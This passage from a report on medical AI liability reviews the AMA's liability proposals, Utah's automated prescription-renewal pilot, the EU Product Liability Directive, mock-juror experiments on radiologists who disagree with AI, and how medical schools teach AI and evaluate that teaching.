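On 29 October 2026 the association published a more detailed framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association reasons that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from every failure, because they do not control how others build and install these tools. The framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical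 AI harms patients*). Its central principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

Two weeks later the AMA called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim describes the main demands:

- Physicians would have legal protection when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
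- An organisation that requires the use of a particular AI product would be responsible if that use led to a harmful error.

The AMA's best example is software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check those inputs. The experiments on automation bias support the AMA on this point, since they show that even careful clinicians miss many of a machine's errors. A rule that makes doctors liable for all of those errors would punish them for a limitation that training has not removed.

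A full shield from lawsuits would give doctors less reason to look for errors, even though they are sometimes the only people able to catch one before it reaches the patient. The protection would also depend heavily on what counts as using a product "as intended". If the manual tells radiologists to read every scan carefully, a manufacturer could argue that a radiologist who missed a bleed had not used the tool as intended, and the radiologist would lose the protection when it was most needed.

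Health technology companies and some hospitals argue instead that doctors who make the final decision are responsible for it, according to *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?*, a 2024 news article. The AMA has made that argument easier to make by calling the technology "augmented intelligence" and insisting that doctors must never rely on it entirely. Hospitals are not united, and Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' lobby group, opposes monitoring duties set without regard to a product's risk.

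Unlike all of these groups, patients need someone who is both legally responsible and able to pay. Lawyers for injured patients opposed earlier limits on malpractice claims, and the AMA's proposal gives them a specific reason for concern. If a device had premarket approval, preemption could block the claim against the manufacturer while the proposed law blocked the claim against the doctor. The patient would then receive nothing unless the hospital was also at fault. The compulsory insurance the AMA calls for would help if a small company had no money, but not if the law barred the claim.

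A middle position is shared liability, in which each party pays according to its part in the harm. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA used this term when he criticised the state medical boards' guidance. Many states already let juries divide responsibility by percentage, so shared liability needs less new law than it might seem. But a jury cannot divide responsibility sensibly without evidence of what the software displayed, which version was running and what the manufacturer knew.

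*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha et al., 2021) discusses another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates injured patients without a finding of blame. The United States does this for some vaccine injuries. Patients would be paid sooner and would not need to explain to a jury how a neural network works. But a flat levy to fund the scheme would charge careful and careless manufacturers the same amount, so the levy would need to be higher for products that cause more injuries.

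### Utah's test case

These arguments all assume that a clinician is involved. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing AI that renews doctors' prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the plan announced in January 2026, the software asks the patient questions, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. The programme excludes controlled substances.

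*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance for the service. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability and that the insurance might be a sign that technology companies are accepting part of the risk. He also described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and answer for them, and said that health systems do so for now.

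**Example – A renewal that should have stopped**

A patient takes a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to a dangerous level in people with failing kidneys. Her kidney function has declined since her last appointment, but she doesn't know this, and the software renews the drug without requiring a recent blood test. She is admitted to hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm.

If a doctor had renewed the prescription, the patient's lawyer would ask whether a competent doctor would have checked the blood test first. The lawyer could ask the same question about the software. The insurance makes the patient more likely to be paid if she wins. But the company might argue that the original doctor should have arranged monitoring. Her lawyer might also prefer to claim the software was a defective product. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the software with a careful doctor,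 a typical doctor or other software.

The insurance shows that at least one insurer was willing to price the risk, but the risk may still be high. Patients' protection depends on the policy's limit and exclusions. An insurer may still become a useful check, because it can demand data on errors and raise the premium if they increase.

Many doctors object to using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March cites Doctronic and asks for model legislation against the practice. Doctors have an economic interest in keeping that work, but a renewal also gives them a chance to notice that a patient's condition has changed. The Utah programme could help settle the dispute if the state publishes how often the software renewed a drug that a doctor would have stopped.

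### The new rules in the European Union

American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

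A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several of the new rules address the problems of proof that Cohen described:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient's claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
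- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. As long as it controls the software, it can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, which matters for devices whose performance drifts. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so until then patients who allege a breach of safety rules will mostly have to rely on device law.

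Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. A licence that left every decision to doctors, like the one in *Sampson*, would therefore not defeat a patient's claim by itself. The manufacturer could still argue that the software was safe and the doctor made the mistake. In many countries, it could also use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

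The directive does not cover ordinary negligence by a doctor or hospital, although a hospital that substantially modifies a device can become liable as its manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, with rules on disclosure and causation to help people bring fault-based claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a radiologist for trusting the brain-bleed tool must therefore rely on national law, which differs between member states. The directive does not bind Great Britain, where product claims fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It remains unclear whether that Act covers software supplied on its own.

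## How mock jurors judge doctors who used AI

Courts have decided too few cases about clinical AI to show how juries treat doctors who use it. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to trial take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. Researchers therefore ask members of the public to judge invented cases. The answers matter even for claims that settle, because lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect.

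These experiments are vignette studies, in which each participant reads a short story and the researchers randomly vary one or two details, such as whether an AI device flagged the scan. If groups that read different versions answer differently, the cause is either the changed detail or chance.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published the main radiology experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults, of whom 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. In both stories, the patient or family sued the radiologist. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that participants answered only yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

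Each story had five versions, two of which disclosed an error rate for the AI. One gave the false omission rate (1% of the scans the AI left unflagged were abnormal), and the other gave the false discovery rate (50% of its alarms were wrong). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

| Version | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer |
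|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who sided with the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the brain-bleed story and 14 points lower in the cancer story than with no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share was about the same as with no AI, and the small differences could be due to chance.

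Part of the penalty may come from hindsight. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the specialist who missed it. The defence can usually reply that the finding looks obvious only in hindsight, but that reply is much weaker if software detected it at the time.

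Disclosing the error rates made a large difference in the brain-bleed story. In the cancer story the changes were only six and seven points, which could easily be chance with roughly 136 people reading each version. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two illnesses and outcomes differed in severity. A defence lawyer therefore has good evidence that error rates help in cases like the brain bleed, but only weak evidence for cases like the cancer one.

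Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because a tool that is wrong about one unflagged scan in a hundred sounds nearly perfect. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good tool missed it.

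The patient's lawyer could also use both numbers against the doctor. If half the alarms are right, an alarm is a strong reason to look again. And a low false omission rate can be falsely reassuring when bleeds are rare.

### One reading or two

In a study published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, the same group tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects jurors' judgments. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

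The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the two versions:

- Single read: the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of 142 participants, 106 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff.
- Double read: the radiologist interpreted the scan without the AI, then again with its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of 140 participants, 74 (52.9%) sided with the plaintiff.

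The 22-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-read result is close to the earlier experiment's result without AI. A second reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI flag, although the double-read study had no version without AI to confirm this.

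The double read changed two things, since the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. According to the preprint, the early opinion alone might be enough. If so, a hospital could get the same protection from a brief first impression, in much less time.

It is also unclear why participants were more lenient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a suggestion that a single read looks like passive deference to the AI. This fits poorly with the case participants judged, in which the radiologist overruled the AI. A simpler possibility is that two readings look more careful than one.

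Bernstein told AJMC that each practice must decide for itself how to weigh reading time against legal risk (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026)). The study did not test whether a double read helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

An older line of experiments concerns treatment. It began by testing Price and colleagues' 2019 view that doctors are legally safest giving standard care, whatever the software recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks.

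Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher scores meant less risk of liability.

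*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions carry more weight there than a lay jury's. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

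| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Higher dose | Higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints one of the doctors' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

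In 2020, mock jurors rated doctors 1.2 points higher for following the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended, but only 0.7 points higher for giving the standard dose. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice scored slightly higher than one who ignored that advice and gave the standard dose. Price and colleagues' reading of the law would suggest the opposite.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a much weaker version of the same pattern among Americans three years later. The AI's backing now raised ratings by about 0.4 points, a third of the earlier effect. The two teams recruited from different online panels, so the change may not reflect a shift in public opinion. In all three of the newer groups, accepting and rejecting the AI's unusual advice received statistically equivalent ratings, meaning any difference was smaller than a margin the researchers had set in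 advance.

German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They judged accepting the AI's advice equally reasonable at both doses, which is surprising because doctors are best able to recognise a fivefold overdose. They came from four university hospitals and may not resemble the specialists courts appoint.

### Where the results agree and clash

In both settings, participants judged doctors more harshly for going against the AI. Participants in the chemotherapy experiment rated doctors higher when the AI agreed with them, but every version of the story included AI, so the experiment could not show whether agreement helped doctors or disagreement hurt them. The radiology experiment included a version without AI, and its results suggest that disagreement hurt them. Participants were not noticeably more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI made the same mistake than when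 there was no AI, unless they also learned the AI's error rate.

The experiments also differ in the overall level of blame. Most participants in the radiology experiment found against the doctor even when no AI was used, while nearly all the average ratings in the chemotherapy story were on the favourable side of the scale. The wording of the questions may explain some of this, since it is easier to agree that a reasonable doctor *could* have made a decision than that a radiologist met the duty of care. People may also forgive a choice of dose more readily than a missed bleed.

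Hospitals may fare worse than doctors when AI is involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that when a harmful event involved AI rather than only a human doctor, people held the hospital more responsible and said they would be more likely to complain or sue. Their reaction was milder if the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. This fits the double-read result, where people also responded better to a doctor who was visibly exercising judgement.

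*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), a representative German survey of 1,653 people, found that respondents also tended to assign moral responsibility to an AI that had advised a doctor, although a court cannot order software to pay.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examined what happens to that blame, using 199 US mock jurors and two non-medical scenarios. About a third of the jurors first assigned some fault to the AI system. After learning that it was not a legal person and could not bear fault, these jurors often moved that share to the person using the system or to the victim. If jurors in a malpractice trial did the same, some of the blame for a faulty device could fall on the doctor or the patient instead of the manufacturer.

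When surveys ask about responsibility in general, without a detailed story, the most common answer is usually the clinician. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a US survey of 500 people, more than 80% said they would hold the mental health professional responsible for an error made with AI. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that allowed several answers, 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

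### What carries over to a real trial

Real jurors spend days on a case that these participants read in minutes. They hear each side's experts disagree about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. They may also hear the radiologist testify, and they have to reach a verdict together.

The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly. Neil Vidmar's 2009 review of research on malpractice juries found that doctors win about three in four of the cases that go to trial, yet most participants in the *NEJM AI* experiment sided with the plaintiff even when no AI was involved. The differences between versions are more likely to hold in real trials, because every version left out the same parts of a trial.

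Deliberation could widen those differences if juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority. Twelve people drawn at random from the single-read group would start with a majority for the plaintiff about 94% of the time, compared with about 47% for the double-read group, which would split evenly in another 22% of cases. But a persuasive expert could narrow the gap by explaining to all jurors how often AI flags are wrong.

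Some cases would never reach a jury, because a judge can end a claim if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. A doctor who clearly gave the standard dose has a good chance of winning that way, so the low ratings for doctors who rejected the AI's unusual advice may matter little. Judges would also decide whether jurors may hear a device's error rate, and the two sides would probably argue over whether to use the manufacturer's figure or the hospital's.

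Participants also knew little law. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the plan for a Romanian study of AI in surgery, does not ask about legal liability after each story because the answers depend on legal assumptions that a short text cannot supply. The *Nature Health* study partly addressed this problem by briefly defining a radiologist's duty of care for participants, but a judge's instructions are much more detailed.

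The chemotherapy result also appeared in a second country and, more weakly, in a second US sample. Both radiology experiments come from one research group and use the same brain-bleed scenario, so an independent replication would add more than another variation by that group.

### Will doctors stop overruling AI?

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or avoiding decisions mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. If they defer to it for that reason, patients would face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up, and everyone would share the cost.

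In the emergency department described earlier, the brain-bleed tool raises 45 false flags per 1,000 scans. If fear of a lawsuit led radiologists to request another scan for one in five of those patients, nine people per 1,000 would have a test they did not need. Deferring to a false flag can also harm a patient directly, as explained above. Participants did not judge that mistake in either radiology experiment, so the finding that disagreeing with the AI is legally risky rests only on cases in which the AI was right.

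All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned that relying on AI uncritically could amount to negligence. Two described defensive habits, such as consulting another specialty before prescribing. One did not know how to record a decision to accept or reject the AI's advice, because the note might later become evidence. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), which quotes some of the same remarks, almost all the physicians felt they needed to keep documenting their reasoning even when they agreed with the software. They also wanted AI tools to give contact details for a trusted human expert.

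Interviews cannot show whether doctors order more tests as a result. In a policy brief covered by Healthcare in Europe, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin warn that expecting doctors to know when to override AI could increase burnout and even errors, but this is also a prediction.

The closest measurement comes from a randomised experiment in China, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). In it, 96 doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's answers and decided whether to change their own. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

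| Responsibility | Average correct out of ten |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 5.9 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 6.0 |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 5.0 |
| Reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed | 7.2 |

Doctors who bore full responsibility did not defer to the AI more than the control group did. Those who shared responsibility agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often, the reverse of what the defensive-medicine argument predicts. Their lower accuracy could be due to chance, but the improvement with reminders probably was not.

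This is weak evidence against the prediction. Each group had only 24 doctors, nobody could sue them, and the control group may have assumed that they were fully responsible anyway. The doctors also couldn't order follow-up tests. A hospital could study follow-up testing from its own records by comparing how often radiologists request another scan after a flag they believe is false with how often they requested one for similar scans before the hospital adopted the tool.

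## What training programmes teach and what it achieves

Many of the safeguards described in earlier sections work only if clinicians know about them. A doctor who has never heard of intended use won't notice when a tool is used outside it. A hospital can miss its deadline for reporting a death because nobody on the ward realised that software might have contributed. Medical schools and professional bodies have begun to teach AI, but they spend much more time on how it works and its ethics than on how regulators and courts treat it.

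### How many clinicians use AI

The share of US physicians who used AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the 2026 figure at 81%, more than double that of 2023. The full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels this 81% "any awareness or use" because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered. The 2023 figure counted only users.

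The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, of whom 1,342 answered this question. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by several kinds of paperwork. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Most of the paperwork tools are probably not medical devices, so the number of doctors who knowingly use an AI medical device is likely far lower than the headline figure. Others may use one without knowing it, for example when the AI is built into a scanner.

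### What they know about authorisation and liability

Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 US internists, cardiologists and oncologists for *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices*. While 41% said they had at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, only 17% said so for medical devices. Cardiologists, who implant many devices, were the most confident about them, according to FDAnews' *Survey Says Physicians Have Limited Understanding of FDA Drug, Device Approvals*. The survey covered devices in general, and doctors may know even less about software.

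Doctors who misunderstand FDA authorisation are likely to trust it too much. UCSF Health's *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process*, an account from the lead researcher's own institution, warns that physicians may believe the FDA's decisions rest on more rigorous data than they do. According to SADS Foundation's *How Much Do Physicians Really Know About FDA Drug and Device Regulation* (2024), 89% of the doctors surveyed wanted the FDA to withdraw a product if evidence gathered after approval did not confirm a benefit. Yet nearly all AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), which usually involves no such confirmatory study.

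There is less evidence on liability. Stoiacovici, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Public Health Practice*, surveyed 93 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at one Romanian teaching centre. Of these, 33 said they knew the liability framework for AI errors. The share was 43% among the 51 who regularly used AI and 26% among the 42 who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of all respondents said they knew the provisions of the EU AI Act.

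American doctors also seem to find liability unclear. When the AMA asked them which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, and that option had the best average rank of the seven offered.

Many clinicians have had little or no training. In the AMA survey, 27% had received none from any source, and only 11% of the rest had received "a lot". *AI in UK Medical Education* cites a British survey in which 193 of 210 trainee doctors called the AI training in their curriculum insufficient. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, found that 22 of 25 cancer specialists had no formal AI training. But all 25 had used a large language model, and five had used one to support clinical decisions.

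Nearly all these figures are self-ratings, and people can misjudge what they know. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of surveys of physicians and trainees, found 76 studies that assessed knowledge of AI, only ten of which used questions with right and wrong answers. Sangha, Redberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *Health Professional Students' Knowledge About FDA Drug and Medical Device Regulation* that nobody had yet measured what students knew about FDA approvals, so they designed a 24-item questionnaire for final-year students.

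### What frameworks and courses cover

A competency framework lists what learners should be able to do, and schools or hospitals must then turn that list into teaching. The broadest framework covered here is the International AI in Medicine Education Working Group's *Global Framework for an AI Curriculum in Medicine* (2025), hosted by the University of Toronto. It covers material from basic concepts to case studies, in seven parts with 24 learning objectives, for health professionals at every level.

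*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) presents a syllabus written by four American radiology and medical physics societies. The syllabus divides the material by role. Users should know a tool's cleared use, read the FDA labelling and understand automation bias. Buyers should also check which patients the manufacturer tested the tool on. Only the part for developers covers the 510(k) and PMA routes.

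The University of Illinois Chicago built a curriculum for about 300 medical students in each year, starting in autumn 2024. *Integrating AI Literacy into Medical Education* (Chang and Sreedhar, 2026) maps each objective to a session. The Massachusetts Medical Society offers practising clinicians a continuing education course on liability, *AI in Practice* (2026). It is a 45-minute recording followed by a test, and doctors who score at least 70% earn 0.75 credits.

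The table compares the four programmes. "Not listed" means the topic is missing from the published objectives or main text, although a teacher might still raise it.

| | Toronto framework | Radiology syllabus | Chicago curriculum | Massachusetts course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | All health professionals and trainees | Imaging professionals, including residents | Medical students | Practising clinicians and managers |
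| Premarket review | Brief overview of regulation | Cleared use for users; routes to market for developers | One objective | Rules for therapy chatbots |
| Incident reporting | Listed | A contact for sudden drops in performance | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liability | Listed | Not listed | Part of the same single objective | Listed |
| Consent | Listed | Not listed | Explaining an output's risks to patients | Listed |
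| Bias | Listed | Listed | At least six sessions | Not listed |

Bias is the most common of these topics in material for students. Wider reviews show a similar emphasis. In *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues (2026) examined 20 studies and found that general AI literacy was the most frequently named competency, alongside skills such as ethical reasoning and critical appraisal. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* found that most radiology teaching introduces basic concepts, clinical applications, ethics and governance.

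Premarket review and incident reporting are much rarer, and even a listed topic can get very little time. In Chicago, the objective on medicolegal rules and the FDA belongs to a pharmacology session on drug discovery. Chang and Sreedhar class it as a discussion within a clinical session. They say such discussions last 15 to 20 minutes, and this one also has to cover how AI changes team roles. Drug approval is also a misleading model for AI devices, because students who learn how the FDA approves a drug may assume that a cleared triage tool has been through comparable trials.

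The Toronto framework mentions incident reporting, but in an objective that also covers liability and the environmental impact of AI. This neglect matters because the FDA's database already omits nearly all the cases that triage tools miss, and doctors who were never taught that near misses are worth reporting are unlikely to report them.

### Whether anyone requires it

Professional bodies mostly recommend this teaching rather than require it. The SADS Foundation article argues that US medical school accreditation standards should include teaching on FDA decisions, and says the subject is rarely covered at any level of medical education. Sangha and colleagues note that curriculum guidelines for medical and pharmacy schools already recommend it. Schools can ignore these guidelines without the risk of losing accreditation that comes with ignoring a standard.

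The published curricula are also based on recommendations. The Chicago curriculum cites competencies from the National Academy of Medicine and the World Health Organization, neither of which accredits medical schools. The Massachusetts course carries accredited credit, so doctors can count its 45 minutes towards any continuing education they need, but they don't have to choose this course.

Gaur and colleagues report that neither the UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, nor the National Health Service has an ethical framework for AI in medical education. *Radiology AI training and assessment* argues that the Royal College of Radiologists should set standards and give trainees enough resources before it examines them on AI. The EU places a legal duty of AI literacy on organisations that provide or use AI, but it prescribes no syllabus.

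Optional teaching reaches few people. *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* (Oftring, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) cites a German study in which 72% of the medical schools surveyed said they offered AI teaching. In a student survey from the same period, 70% of students said they had never had any teaching on digital topics. These results can both be true because most of the AI courses were electives, and only two schools had made AI a separate subject in the core curriculum.

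### Three published sessions

Three US medical schools published their sessions in 2026 in enough detail for other schools to copy them. All three taught a whole class, so their results are not limited to enthusiasts who chose an elective.

**Insurance denials at Albert Einstein College of Medicine**

Fernandes, Lisker and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a Novel Case-Based Session for Medical Students*, describe a compulsory 60-minute discussion for 170 second-year students in autumn 2024. It ran as follows:

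1. Students spent about an hour on preparation, including a short reading on a proposed code of conduct for AI in health care.
2. Facilitators had 45 minutes of training on the day, and an optional 45-minute lecture covered the basics of AI.
3. Students split into 13 groups of about 13, each with one or two facilitators.
4. Each group discussed a patient with depression and anxiety whose insurer uses a large language model to review prescriptions. The model refuses the patient's drug because cheaper ones have not been tried.
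5. Students asked how such a system learns, how to prevent bias, how to balance cost against need, and what the refusal does to the relationship between doctor and patient. They then applied the four standard principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's choices (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.
6. In groups of three or four, they wrote a few sentences on what they had learned, and ChatGPT summarised the answers for the class.

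The only assessment was an anonymous survey, which 94 students (55%) completed. They rated their understanding of every topic higher after the session than before it, and their support for keeping the session in the course averaged 4.36 out of 5.

The case raises bias and transparency well, but an insurer's payment software is probably not a medical device, and no clinician in the case has to decide whether to trust the software. A teacher wanting to cover devices could keep the format and replace the insurer's software with the brain-bleed tool.

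**Breast screening at UT Health San Antonio**

*Introduction to Fundamental AI and Ethical Considerations* (Cunningham, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes three hours of teaching for 236 first-year students during the 2025–2026 academic year. A one-hour lecture explained how language models work, why they produce false information, how to write a good prompt and how the four ethical principles apply. Students then spent up to two hours on a case about breast cancer screening, in groups of 12 to 16, each with a faculty facilitator.

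Students asked a language model of their choice the clinical question and compared the answers with published screening guidelines. Different prompts produced different advice for the same patient, which showed students why somebody has to check the advice. The exercises covered bias, transparency, informed consent and privacy, and the closing discussion included whether doctors who use AI will keep their own skills. The facilitators' guide linked to current Texas law, which requires doctors to tell patients about some uses of AI.

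Afterwards, 97 students (41%) took a voluntary quiz of five multiple-choice questions and scored an average of 3.77. Weaker students had the most trouble with a question about transparency and using AI output in decisions about patients. In the survey, self-rated knowledge rose for all five objectives, though for several the typical student moved only from "slightly" to "moderately" knowledgeable.

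**Computer vision at SUNY Upstate**

*A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education* (Schulman, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-hour online session for 140 fourth-year students about to become residents. Three students with a background in machine learning or engineering had each written a 20-minute case, one on marking up X-rays, one on grading tumours under the microscope and one on analysing images of the retina. The project team had looked through the FDA's list of AI devices for existing uses.

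Every case opened with a patient and questions about diagnosis or treatment. It then introduced a difficulty in the patient's care and an AI tool that might solve it, and explained one or two technical ideas. Next, it raised a legal, ethical or practical problem, such as who is liable for an error or who owns the images, and then returned to the patient.

Students filled in a short survey before and after the training. The share who gave AI teaching the top score for importance rose from 21% to 42%. In their comments, students asked for more on legal liability, which was one of their main ethical concerns. The survey did not test what they had learned about liability.

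### What the evaluations measured

Teaching is often evaluated with the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether learners liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether results such as patients' health improve. The table also lists the German elective, which included 20 hours on AI and its technical, legal and ethical limits.

| Course | Who answered | Opinions and self-ratings | Test of knowledge | Conduct with patients |
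|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 94 of 170 | Yes | No | No |
| San Antonio | 97 of 236 | Yes | Five questions, only afterwards | No |
| SUNY Upstate | 101 before and 81 after, of 140 | Yes | No | No |
| German elective | 35 of 35 | Group interviews | No | No |

All four evaluations recorded what learners thought, one tested knowledge and none measured how learners later treated patients. None had a control group or a follow-up months later to check what students remembered. Chicago goes a little further, using multiple-choice tests and graded simulations, but Chang and Sreedhar report only a "positive trend" in the test results, without figures, because no class has finished the curriculum yet.

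The self-ratings at Einstein and San Antonio come from a retrospective survey, in which students rated at the end of the session both what they knew now and what they had known before it. This avoids the problem that students often don't realise how little they know until they have been taught. But it also shows them what answer their teachers hope for, and students who have just spent three hours on a subject are likely to report some progress. The San Antonio quiz is less prone to this bias, but students didn't take the same quiz beforehand, so nobody can tell how many of the 3.77 correct answers came from the teaching.

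SUNY Upstate had the best design of the four because its survey also asked about terms the session had not covered. Students ticked the terms they were familiar with from a list of 12. The session had covered five of these, including "neural network", "training and testing sets" and "sensitivity and specificity", but not the other seven, which included "backpropagation" and "large language model".

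| | Average rise in students who ticked the term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five terms the session covered | 23.9 percentage points | 20.9 to 30.8 |
| Seven terms it did not cover | 5.6 percentage points | 2.0 to 9.4 |

If students had felt more confident just from spending an hour on AI, or if the less interested ones had skipped the second survey, familiarity with the two groups of terms should have risen by similar amounts. The gap of about 18 points is therefore a fair estimate of how much the teaching itself increased familiarity. But a student can recognise the word "specificity" without being able to explain why five alarms in six might be wrong. Before the session, only 47% of these students, who were months from starting work as doctors, ticked "sensitivity and specificity" as familiar in the context of AI.

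The closest evidence on conduct comes from the trial in Pakistan described earlier. All the doctors in it had taken 20 hours of AI training, far more than any of the three US sessions offered, but flawed advice from ChatGPT still lowered their scores. Because no untrained doctors took part, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

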